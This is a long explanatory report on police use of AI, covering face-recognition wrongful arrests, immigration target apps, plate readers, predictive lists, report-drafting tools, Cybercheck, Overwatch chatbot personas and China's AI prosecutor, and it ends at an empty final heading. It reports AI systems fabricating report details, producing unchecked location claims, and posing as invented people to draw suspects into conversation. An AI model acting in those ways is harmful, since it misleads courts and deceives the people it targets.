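In another Jacksonville case, uncovered by The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026), face recognition software seems to have matched photographs to the right person, but he had not committed the crime. A man trying to entice an undercover officer, who was posing online as a 13-year-old girl, had sent pictures of a supermarket assistant manager called Nick, taken from the internet, and claimed they were of himself. The software led police to Nick, and they arrested him at work. He spent a night in jail and then had to live apart from his children, the younger of whom was seven months old. The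 case cost him $45,000 in legal fees and lost wages before prosecutors dropped it. More accurate software would not have helped him, but The Florida Trib says ordinary detective work would have led to the man who sent the messages.

### Why nobody knows the error rate

The ACLU's count of wrongful arrests goes back to 2019. Yu and Wessler, two of its lawyers, put the number at 14 when they added Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman arrested on a warrant from Maryland, where she had never been. The ACLU counted 15 in its complaint of 13 July 2026. By late September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a police reform group, knew of at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

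These figures are minimums. Williams's arrest took place in June 2021 but became public only in April 2026, and some cases will never become public. Wessler says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, in which case the suspect may never learn why they suspected him. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail would not appear in the count either.

Calculating an error rate also requires the number of arrests that follow a face match, and the United States has no national record of that. The number of searches can't replace it, because many searches lead to no arrest and some cases involve several searches. Middleburg Heights, an Ohio suburb of 15,000 people, ran 1,377 searches in 2025, almost four a day, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. If a town that small runs so many, the national total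 must be very large. Without a count of the arrests that follow a match, fifteen wrongful arrests could be a tiny share of them or a few visible examples of a common mistake.

### What the police say

Robert Swanson, the police chief in Middleburg Heights, says that identifications that used to take weeks or months now take minutes, and that some would once have been impossible. In one shoplifting case, his officers ran store footage through Clearview AI and compared the results with a driving licence photograph. Two weeks later, police say, the suspect returned to the same store in the same clothes, and they arrested him on a warrant. The clothes were useful evidence because the software had not used them to identify him. Swanson says that matches are not evidence and only give his officers direction.

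The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office takes the same position, calling face recognition one tool among many. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida database, goes further and says the results are "never 'matches'". In its view, the officer in Dillon's case was wrong to find probable cause based solely on a face search. In fact, O'Connell also had the manager's identification, but the criticism is fair if that identification only repeated the search result.

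Police also point to the officials who approved their warrants. The Jacksonville Beach department said the decision to go ahead was solely the State Attorney's. FindLaw reports that Zibolski made a similar point about Lipps, saying that the county prosecutor asked for the warrant and a judge agreed there was probable cause. Both arguments depend on what the officials knew. O'Connell's application gave the impression that a witness and a computer had independently identified the same man, which would leave a judge little reason to refuse.

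Police can also lose a case by concealing a face recognition search. After Clearview AI helped Cleveland detectives find Qeyeon Tolbert, a murder suspect, they searched his home and seized a gun they said was the murder weapon. The trial judge excluded the evidence from the home because the warrant application had not mentioned face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*.

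### What counts as corroboration

Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, raises the simplest legal question because, by Osorio's account, Kilmer's only evidence was a face recognition match. Kilmer then obtained a warrant without telling the court that his "investigative tools" were a face recognition program. ID Tech reports that on 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Fourth Amendment forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

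Kilmer relied on *Snyder v. United States*, an earlier appeal decision holding that an officer does not make a false arrest merely by failing to verify information. According to Diario Judicial, Meredith distinguished *Snyder* because nobody had accused the officer in that case of misleading a judge, and because the information came from an FBI file, which an officer has more reason to trust than an unchecked AI result.

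Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that no court had yet held that relying on face recognition alone was unconstitutional. Meredith answered that existing cases already barred officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence or obtaining arrests with recklessly false statements. He also thought the violation was obvious enough to need no precedent. He compared it to a detective seeking a warrant for whichever passer-by a Magic 8 Ball picked, which he said any reasonable officer would know was not enough.

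The ruling came before either side had produced evidence, so Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer could still win immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio claims. The ruling also does not bind other courts, because it is a trial court decision.

A line-up can change the outcome of a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search produced her photograph and the victim picked her from a line-up. She spent ten hours in jail before police accepted that they had the wrong woman. According to White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling in August 2025 but dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Levy found that Woodruff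 had not shown a lack of probable cause. The officer had not immediately known of evidence that ruled her out as an accomplice.

Dillon's case falls between Osorio's and Woodruff's. O'Connell had a witness, as the Detroit officer did, but he allegedly knew of evidence in Dillon's favour and left it out. If a court treats the line-up as independent corroboration, Dillon's suit depends largely on those omissions.

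Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up based on that match. The city accepted these rules in 2024, when it paid Robert Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit. Police had arrested him at home in January 2020, in front of his family, after a false match and a line-up linked him to a shoplifting. They held him overnight before showing him images from the store's cameras, as Jones (2026) recounts in a law review note, and he told them the man wasn't him. He spent about 30 hours in custody, which a careful comparison before the arrest might have prevented.

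Those rules would have barred Dillon's arrest. They would also have barred Osorio's, if his account is accurate, and Richardson's, based on the public evidence. Lipps's case is less clear, because the Fargo detective added his own comparison of the photographs. The rules would protect someone in her position only if they treated an officer's impression of a likeness as part of the match. Bank records, fingerprints or phone locations would be better corroboration, because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

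### An alert that leads straight to a stop

Police need only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, so an alert can lead to an armed stop before any prosecutor or judge has seen the evidence. In October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's crisp packet as a possible gun. The software, made by Omnilert, analyses security camera footage and sends suspicious images to people to check.

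The school district's security staff checked the image and cancelled the alert. The principal, who had not realised it was cancelled, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the 16-year-old, Taki Allen, and searched him, but found no weapon. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended. The system did send the image to people who recognised the mistake, but their correction did not reach the officers in time to prevent the stop.

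## Target lists and the tracking of people

Police use a target list to decide whom to look for. The list starts with records about many people, whereas a face search or a gun alert starts with an event, such as a theft or an object on camera. Government agencies and companies collected most of the records for other purposes, such as licensing cars, processing visas or paying for medical care.

### How separate records become one profile

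A program can only join two records that have something in common. A number plate leads to a vehicle registration, which gives the owner's name and address. The name and date of birth may lead to an immigration file, and the address to other people who have lived there. Phone data can show where a handset is at night. The match is usually correct if both records contain the same unique number. Otherwise the program compares names, birth dates and addresses, and treats two records as one person's if they are similar enough.

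A name and a birth date identify people less reliably than one might expect. Suppose 10,000 people share a common name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. Each has a 42 per cent chance of sharing a birth date with at least one of the others.

Once a system has built the profiles, it can rank them or map where the people seem to live. Police start with the highest scores on a ranked list, or go where the points on a map are densest. Anyone who lives or parks near those points may then come under scrutiny too, even if the system holds no record of them.

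Each join can introduce an error. Suppose agents follow a car because its owner is on a list, and the chances that each step is right are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Step | Chance it is right |
|---|---|
| The camera or agent read the plate correctly | 98% |
| The registration is current | 95% |
| The owner is driving | 70% |
| The program linked the owner to the right immigration file | 95% |
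| The file is up to date | 85% |

If the errors are independent, the chance that all five steps are right is 53 per cent, the product of the five figures.

Copying can also make a mistake look confirmed. If a data company copies an old address from a government file and sells it to another agency, two databases agree only because one copied the other. A program that rates an address as more reliable when several databases contain it will then give the wrong address a higher rating. Correcting the original file does not correct the copies. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports on court records from Maine showing that data Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds on a person can feed the screening done by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol. Both agencies belong to the Department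 of Homeland Security (DHS).

### Elite and the Woodburn arrests

On 30 October 2025 ICE agents arrested a woman, identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-, in Woodburn, Oregon, and took her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington. That same day she asked a federal court to release her, and ICE let her go within days. Her case, *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, became a class action over arrests without warrants. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered the agents involved to testify. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes what officers said under oath about an app called Elite.

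One officer described Elite as a map of the United States, "kind of like Google Maps", showing people with an "immigration nexus". That nexus could be as little as one past dealing with the immigration authorities, so the map could include people who had immigrated lawfully and since become citizens, whom ICE has no power to deport. The testimony also described Elite's leads as, "generally speaking", "not accurate". One officer said that the app drew on several sources and offered probabilities rather than certainty. The testimony gives no figure for the app's precision, but it shows that officers knew its leads were unreliable.

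404 Media's *'ELITE'* (2026), based on a user guide for the Elite app, reports that the data analysis company Palantir built the app. According to the guide, Elite scores each address on how likely a given person is to live there, and takes some addresses from the federal health department.

The Woodburn operation began with "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office, which sent a team to an apartment complex. In a group chat, an officer called the site "target rich", meaning that several vehicles there belonged to people connected to a criminal or immigration matter. Agents read out number plates at random to a colleague, who looked them up. They saw a man get into a white van, and a check of the plate showed that the van's owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming that the driver was the owner, which is also the weakest step in the invented example above.

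During the arrests, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify, DHS's phone app for identifying people. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second photograph returned someone else. The agents arrested her anyway. The judge noted that only fingerprints could have settled who she was. One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which would have given the team a reason to act on doubtful leads.

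Even a correct identification would not by itself have justified arresting M-J-M-A- without a warrant. Federal law allows immigration agents to make a warrantless arrest only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the agents can get a warrant. The agents could not determine from Elite's map or a face match whether M-J-M-A- was likely to flee.

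Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction on 4 February 2026 and gave his full reasons on 27 February. He found that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they expected to find agricultural workers. He called the team's later claim that it had suspected smuggling or trafficking unfounded and a pretext. He also warned that the apps' data could be wrong and lead agents to people who were in the country lawfully.

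The government replied that it had already solved the problem with a memo of 28 January from Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director. The memo told agents to assess and record the likelihood of escape before every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai doubted that agents were following it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, his order bars warrantless arrests in Oregon unless the arresting agent has first found probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape. ICE must also report on its warrantless arrests every 30 days.

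The injunction covers arrests and does not stop ICE from using either app. It is also provisional, because Kasubhai decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win. The government appealed on 6 April, and Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* still listed the case as active in November.

### Mobile Fortify and the Illinois suit

Mobile Fortify runs on an agent's phone and captures a person's face or fingerprints. It compares them with several federal databases, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. One is the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP uses to check travellers' faces at the border. Another holds the Border Patrol's enforcement records, and a third stores immigration histories and past encounters with DHS.

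These details come from a suit that Illinois and Chicago filed on 12 January 2026 to challenge Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration enforcement campaign that began in the Chicago area in September 2025. The complaint alleges that DHS launched Mobile Fortify around June 2025 and had since used it more than 100,000 times, which averages roughly 450 to 500 times a day. It also alleges that DHS keeps every face image and fingerprint for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen and the agents make no arrest.

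In one incident described in the complaint, agents handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago resident who had told them he was a citizen but had no identification with him. They put him in an unmarked vehicle, scanned his face, confirmed his citizenship and let him go. In another, agents stopped two teenagers near a high school in Aurora, Illinois. When a 16-year-old said he was a citizen but did not have his school ID with him, one agent asked another, "Can you do facial?" DHS will have his photograph until he is 31 if the alleged retention period is right.

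Gutierrez was already in handcuffs when agents scanned him. Defenders of the app could still cite his case, since a quick search may clear a citizen who has left his papers at home, but a search that finds nothing can't clear anyone. Illinois and Chicago argue that federal law allows agents to collect biometrics inside the country only after deportation proceedings have begun. According to a DHS privacy analysis quoted in the complaint, agents may scan anyone they "encounter" and that person's "associates", and will not know beforehand who is a citizen.

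Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* describes a 2023 DHS directive under which a face match could not be the sole basis for enforcement, and trained people had to check it before anyone acted. The complaint alleges that DHS cancelled the directive by 14 February 2025. When a federal privacy board later asked whether the directive still applied, DHS could not say.

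ICE may since have gone to the opposite extreme. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" finding of a person's status that an officer could accept over a birth certificate. That would give the app formal authority over who counts as a citizen. The Oregon testimony is evidence against this, since the officer openly doubted the result.

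In March 2026 DHS asked the court to dismiss the Illinois suit, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the complaint stated no valid legal claim. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed it on 30 November because the state and city lacked standing (the right to bring the case). By the time they sued, many agents had left Illinois, so the threat of future harm was speculative. She added that she "does not condone" the government's actions (Miller 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*). She gave the plaintiffs until 1 February 2027 to file a narrower complaint.

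World Journal's *伊州與芝城提告移民執法過當案 遭駁回* notes that Ellis did not decide whether the tactics were lawful. No court has therefore tested the allegations about Mobile Fortify in this case. A campaign that moves from city to city can end before a local government gets to court. Illinois and Chicago waited four months to sue, whereas M-J-M-A- sued on the day of her arrest.

### Networks of plate readers

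A plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate into text and stores it with the time and place. If the plate is on a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles, police get an alert. The system keeps a record of the other cars too, so officers can later look up where a car has been.

Flock Safety supplies plate readers to police forces across the United States. Its cameras also record a car's make, colour and distinctive features such as a roof rack, so officers can search for a car without knowing its plate. By default Flock deletes records after 30 days. Each police force decides which others may search its records, and many share them nationwide. An officer normally has to enter a reason for a search but does not need a judge's approval.

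Data sharing can give an agency access that it does not formally have. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (2025) found more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had made for federal agencies or for immigration enforcement, although ICE had no contract with Flock. Requiring officers to enter a reason for each search is weak protection if nobody checks the reasons. The Wichita Eagle reported in 2024 that the police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, had used Flock cameras to track his former girlfriend and her new partner 228 times in about four months. He entered a missing child as one of his reasons.

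A single misread character on a license plate can lead to an armed stop. In 2023, police in Española, New Mexico, held a 21-year-old woman and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint after a Flock camera confused a 2 with a 7. A correctly read plate can also be matched to the wrong record. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers ordered Brittney Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six, out of their car at gunpoint because its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. Checking the state or the type of vehicle would have exposed the mistake. The city later paid $1.9 million to settle the family's lawsuit.

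American courts disagree about when police need a warrant to search these records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need one to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location history, because that history gives such a full picture of the person's life. Plate readers reveal less, since they record a car only when it passes a camera, but a dense enough network could reveal almost as much.

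Two federal trial judges have rejected challenges to entire networks of license plate readers. Judge Martha Pacold sided with Illinois in March 2025, according to the Cook County Record's *Illinois Automated License Plate Reader Camera Scans Aren’t Unconstitutional Searches, Judge Says* (2025). In January 2026, Judge Mark Davis ruled for Norfolk, Virginia, because the drivers suing the city had not shown that its Flock cameras could track the whole of a person's movements.

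The Oklahoma judge in Malisa Kyle's case ruled the other way in 2026, holding that the deputy's plate-reader search required a warrant. But the Illinois and Norfolk drivers objected to the cameras recording everyone, while Kyle objected to one search that reconstructed a month of her travel, so a court could allow the cameras and still require a warrant for a search like that. All three are trial court decisions, so the question remains open.

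### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Police were ranking people by predicted risk long before Elite. In 2013 the Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model used arrest records, including whether someone had been arrested alongside people who later became homicide victims. The department sent the names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene before anyone was shot.

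Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for RAND, an American research organisation. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. They also used past homicide figures to estimate how many killings the city would have had without the programme. People on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed, and the programme had no detectable effect on the city's homicides. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

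The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list, which was meant partly to protect people, to find suspects for unsolved shootings. But they could match people only on characteristics in the data, so those on the list may also have committed more shootings. The study covered only the first version of the model. Chicago later revised it and scored almost 400,000 people before abandoning it in 2019. The city's inspector general reported in 2020 that the scores were unreliable and that the model had counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

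Predictions based on arrests can also send police back to the same places, because an arrest records where officers were as well as where a crime took place. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have left 60 arrests on record in one and 40 in the other. A program sends an extra patrol to the first district, where it makes 10 arrests a week. After ten weeks the totals are 160 and 40, and the first district's share has risen from 60 to 80 per cent, although both districts still have the same amount of crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) shows mathematically how this can continue until a program sends nearly every patrol to one place. Including crimes that victims report, which do not depend on where officers patrol, weakens the effect but does not remove it.

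### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The Chinese authorities built a much more extensive system in Xinjiang, a north-western region where many Uyghurs and other Muslims live. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones, vehicles and home visits, and flags people for officials to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained the police app connected to the platform and examined its code with help from a security company. The app prompted officers to investigate people for reasons such as using too much electricity or using a phone registered to someone else.

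The code showed what could trigger an investigation, and a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, gives evidence of what happened to the people investigated. Human Rights Watch analysed the list in *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020). The platform had flagged the people on it, and officials had then detained them, mostly for lawful and non-violent behaviour. The entry for one woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T, gave "links to sensitive countries" as the reason. She had received four calls from a foreign number, and her sister answered when Human Rights Watch called it.

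A list of detainees omits people whom officials investigated but did not detain, so it cannot show how often a flag led to detention. A police bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 gives a better indication. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps, and held another 706 on criminal charges.

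## AI systems that do a detective's work

Xinjiang's platform gave officials names and reasons for suspicion, and the officials did the investigating. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it, can now do some of that work as well. The tools differ in how much they do before an officer sees the result:

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who signs | How far it runs without an officer |
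|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching evidence | Case files, phone data, video, recorded jail calls | Passages, a summary or an alert | Nobody, until an officer uses the result in an affidavit | One question at a time, though call monitoring can run continuously |
| Building a timeline | The same records, with dates and times | A list of events in order | The same | The whole timeline |
| Proposing a suspect or next step | Case details, names, online data | A name, a location or a line of inquiry | The officer who seeks the warrant | In some products, from the case details to a finished report |
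| Drafting a police report | Body-camera audio | A narrative with gaps to fill | The reporting officer | A complete first draft |
| Posing as someone online | A persona and a type of suspect | Messages and possible suspects | The officer who relies on them | Unclear, because the maker keeps the details secret |

### Searching the case file

In June 2026 the digital forensics company Exterro said that the FBI had used its AI platform in the 48 hours between an attack on the White House Correspondents' Dinner and the charges against Cole Thomas Allen. Exterro couldn't share how the FBI had used it, according to Axios' *How AI helped the FBI investigate the White House Correspondents' Dinner attack* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026) reports that police in Cape May County, New Jersey,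 have tried AI on the decades-old case of a missing 11-year-old boy, hoping to find clues that detectives had overlooked.

A typical search tool turns recordings into text and cuts all the text into short passages. It converts each passage into a vector of numbers, much as a face recognition program does with a face. When a detective asks a question, the tool converts the question too, finds the passages with the closest vectors and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer.

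The model reads only the passages the search retrieves, so its answer omits anything the search missed. Suppose a burglary file contains 5,000 passages and the tool retrieves 20. The detective suspects Daniel Smith and asks what connects him to the burglary. A neighbour told police that "Danny" was at her flat all night, but her statement mentions neither Smith's surname nor the burglary, and it isn't among the 20. The answer lists the evidence against Smith and leaves out his alibi. If the detective saves that answer in the file, later searches may retrieve it as if it were new evidence. His first theory would then influence later answers, even though every original passage is genuine and the model invented nothing.

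The detective can reduce this risk by asking what evidence points away from Smith and by asking the same questions about other people. American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that favours the accused, but they are unlikely to hand over evidence of an alibi that nobody on their side has noticed.

Some tools search for signs of crime without a query from an investigator. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025 that Securus, which provides phone services to prisons, had trained a model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and was testing tools that scan calls for signs of planned crimes. Securus said its monitoring had helped disrupt trafficking and gang activity but gave no example of a case the new models had uncovered.

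### Drafting the police report

Sergeant Matt Gilmore of the Oklahoma City police would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search with his police dog. An AI tool drafted the report in eight seconds from his body camera's audio. Gilmore told the Associated Press (2024) that the report was "100% accurate" and better than anything he could have written. It included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which Gilmore did not remember hearing. The detail may have been correct, but a court reading the signed report may assume that Gilmore remembered it himself.

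The best-known tool, Draft One, comes from the camera maker Axon and uses OpenAI's technology, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. The software transcribes body-camera audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in the gaps, edits the text and submits it as his own report.

Models sometimes misinterpret recorded audio. In Heber City, Utah, a draft police report described an officer turning into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* cites this as an example of AI's tendency to make things up. Any officer who reads the draft will catch that error, but he may not notice if the model has attributed one man's threat to another.

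Omissions from a report are harder to notice than invented details. Audio does not record a suspect silently raising his hands, or walking in a straight line when an officer thinks he is drunk. Unless the officer adds such facts, the report will lack evidence that might help the defence.

*How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that some officers use publicly available AI tools. Judge Sara Ellis described an example in a November 2025 opinion on immigration agents' use of force in Chicago. An agent gave ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asked it to write the narrative for his report. With so little information, a model has to guess the missing details to produce a full narrative.

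### Do the drafts save time, and are they accurate?

Axon advertises Draft One with a testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said that it cut their report-writing time by 82 per cent. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test of such claims, a preregistered randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. Officers who used Draft One did not write reports significantly faster than those who worked without it.

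A draft written in eight seconds may not save time, because the officer still has to correct errors and add what the microphone missed. Even so, 48 per cent of the officers who had used the tool believed it had saved them time, which is a reason to distrust testimonials. Manchester stopped using it in 2024, Techdirt reports, and so did Anchorage, Alaska, which also found no time savings. These results concern an early version, and newer models may do better. But a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

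The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a blind experiment by Adams et al. that drew attention in 2026. In it, 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, who had spent an average of almost 22 years approving reports, reviewed 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them drafted with the AI tool Draft One. The reviewers did not know which reports involved AI and guessed no better than chance. They rated the AI reports significantly lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, according to the ACLU. Their ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly between the two groups of reports.

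The finding on accuracy is inconclusive. It rests on only 20 AI reports, and the reviewers rated how accurate a report seemed rather than checking it against what happened. The AI reports scored lower on all six of the study's measures, but the measures probably aren't independent, because a reviewer who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything. If they were independent, six results in the same direction would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

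Approval rates are more worrying for anyone relying on supervisors to catch mistakes. Reviewers approved about 22 per cent of reports whether or not AI had helped write them, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones less accurate and less complete.

Axon's own research is more favourable. Axon (2024) says it commissioned or conducted a double-blind study of report quality and two studies of racial bias. It says the bias studies detected no statistically significant difference between races in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words. That result does not prove there is no difference. Ian Adams, the criminologist and former police officer who led the independent research, says no independent evaluation supports what vendors tell police departments.

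### Whether police must keep the first draft

After using Axon's Draft One, an officer signs an acknowledgement that he has reviewed the text, then copies it into his report. In July 2025 the digital rights group EFF reported that the draft disappeared once the officer closed the window. An Axon manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

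If the AI draft of an officer's report is deleted, nobody can tell which words the officer wrote, or whether he edited the text at all. Body-camera footage doesn't show this, since it records only what happened at the scene. In 2026 an Arizona commissioner released a driver because he couldn't tell how much of the trooper's statement AI had written. He could have found out by comparing the draft with the final version. The argument for deleting AI drafts is that the officer is responsible only for the version he signs, and a defence lawyer could use the software's mistakes to suggest that the officer changed his story.

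California's SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, requires police who use AI to write a report to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Police must also keep a record of who used the AI and of any footage that went into the report. According to a California Legislature analysis, the officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true, and the report must name every AI program used and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."

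Public defenders supported the bill. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield, who heads their state association, argued that police narratives too often become "the default truth". A retained draft helps defence lawyers only if they ask for it and have time to compare it with the footage.

Utah acted earlier but requires less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI. A police report written with generative AI must include a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have read the report for accuracy. Police don't have to keep the draft.

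Utah considered going further in 2026. As introduced, the *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* would have required police to publish which safeguards they switch on in their AI tools, such as a minimum amount of human editing or a setting that plants obvious errors in a draft to check whether the officer removes them. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but it failed in the House on 6 March, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

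### Cybercheck

On 2 August 2020 gunmen in Akron, Ohio, fired on a car and killed a 20-month-old boy, Tyree Halsell. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but location data from Sprint and Google did not place him at the scene. In August 2022 a Canadian company, Global Intelligence, sent the police a three-page report from its Cybercheck system that placed him there.

Cybercheck's maker says the software needs only public data, according to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024). An investigator enters details of the case, and the software builds a "cyber profile" from a person's names, email addresses and other online identifiers. It then reports which wireless networks the profile's devices have contacted, and when. Adam Mosher, the company's founder, testified that no human takes part in producing the report after the investigator enters the details.

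Mendoza's lawyer noticed that a police employee had apparently typed the wrong date. Cybercheck had placed Mendoza at the address on 20 August, 18 days after the shooting, with "93.13 percent accuracy". The company later produced a second report with the correct date and everything else unchanged, including the time of day, the networks and the accuracy figure. The company stands by both reports and says that a device often returns to the same place. Phones generally do, but that doesn't explain how every other detail could be identical. If the software gives the same answer for both dates, its answer isn't evidence of where Mendoza was on the day of the shooting.

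Nobody could check further, because Cybercheck keeps neither its source data nor a record of how it calculates accuracy. Researchers at the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists, told Wired that learning when a device had contacted a network would normally require access to the device, the network's logs or the radio signal itself, none of which is public.

Mosher testified that only one of 2,900 location searches since January 2021 had been wrong. But Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation, which submitted more than a dozen cases to Cybercheck under a $30,000 trial contract, decided not to sign another. In one case, an email provider told the bureau that an account Cybercheck had linked to a suspect had never existed. An analyst in Mississippi said that Cybercheck's suspects in a missing child case were "completely false". Police in Aurora, Colorado, said that it had helped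 in two of five cases, though neither had led to an arrest.

Mosher also testified that the University of Saskatchewan had peer-reviewed the system. The university denied this, according to an NBC News report that the AI Incident Database reposted.

Prosecutors withdrew the Mendoza reports two days before a hearing on whether they were reliable enough for trial, and withdrew Cybercheck evidence in three other Ohio murder cases. A Texas prosecutor gave up on using a Cybercheck report halfway through a similar hearing because nobody could find the printer that a suspect's device had supposedly contacted. Mendoza pleaded guilty, and a Texas jury convicted the other man without the report. The Ohio prosecutor's office says that in the cases that went to trial, Cybercheck's findings matched what detectives had found. If so, those cases did not depend on Cybercheck, and they don't show that it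 is reliable when detectives have found nothing.

Two Ohio murder trials ended in convictions after defence lawyers did not challenge the admission of Cybercheck evidence. In New York, state police used Cybercheck in making an arrest for the killing of Megan McDonald about 20 years earlier, but the special prosecutor told News 12 that she had not relied on it. A suspect can therefore be detained partly because of evidence that no jury will hear.

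### Overwatch's invented people

In the Jacksonville case that led police to the wrong man, an officer posed online as a 13-year-old girl. Massive Blue, a New York company, sells software called Overwatch that takes over this kind of role. It scans social media and other open sites for possible suspects, then adopts a persona to engage them, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* describes one persona, "Jason", as a shy bilingual teenager who likes anime and hiking. Other personas include escorts, sex traffickers and a "college protester".

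The company calls Overwatch a "force multiplier", but it had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024, according to *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, for which 404 Media obtained the company's documents through public records requests. Pinal County, Arizona, agreed to pay $360,000 for Overwatch. Yuma County, also in Arizona, tried it but did not renew its contract.

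Massive Blue's co-founder refused to explain how the product works, saying that doing so could endanger investigations and victims, so it is unclear whether an officer approves each message or only reads the conversation afterwards. This matters because a persona that keeps bringing up a crime may talk someone into it. A complete log would show who first suggested the crime. The protester persona poses another risk because the people it draws into conversation may be doing nothing illegal.

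### The Pudong prosecutor

In December 2021 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers had built an AI "prosecutor" and tested it at the Shanghai Pudong People's Procuratorate, China's largest district prosecution office. The software extracted about 1,000 features from a written description of a case and proposed a charge. Its developers trained it on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020. It could identify eight common crimes, including theft, dangerous driving, credit card fraud and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence that Chinese authorities often use against critics.

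A Chinese AI program that chooses criminal charges picks the right one more than 97 per cent of the time, according to its developers. No outside test has confirmed that figure, and it is unclear what they counted as right. If they counted any match with the charge a human prosecutor brought, the program could score 97 per cent while repeating prosecutors' mistakes. Verdicts would reveal few of those mistakes, because Chinese courts convict more than 99 per cent of defendants.

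The program also depended on a person's description of the case, so it could not discover that a witness had lied or that police had arrested the wrong man. The developers hoped it would relieve prosecutors of routine work. A prosecutor in Guangzhou asked the newspaper whether the prosecutor, the machine or the algorithm's designer would be responsible for the program's errors. The report did not show that the program had ever charged anyone without a prosecutor's approval, despite headlines about a machine that could press charges by itself.

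### When an AI system reports its own user

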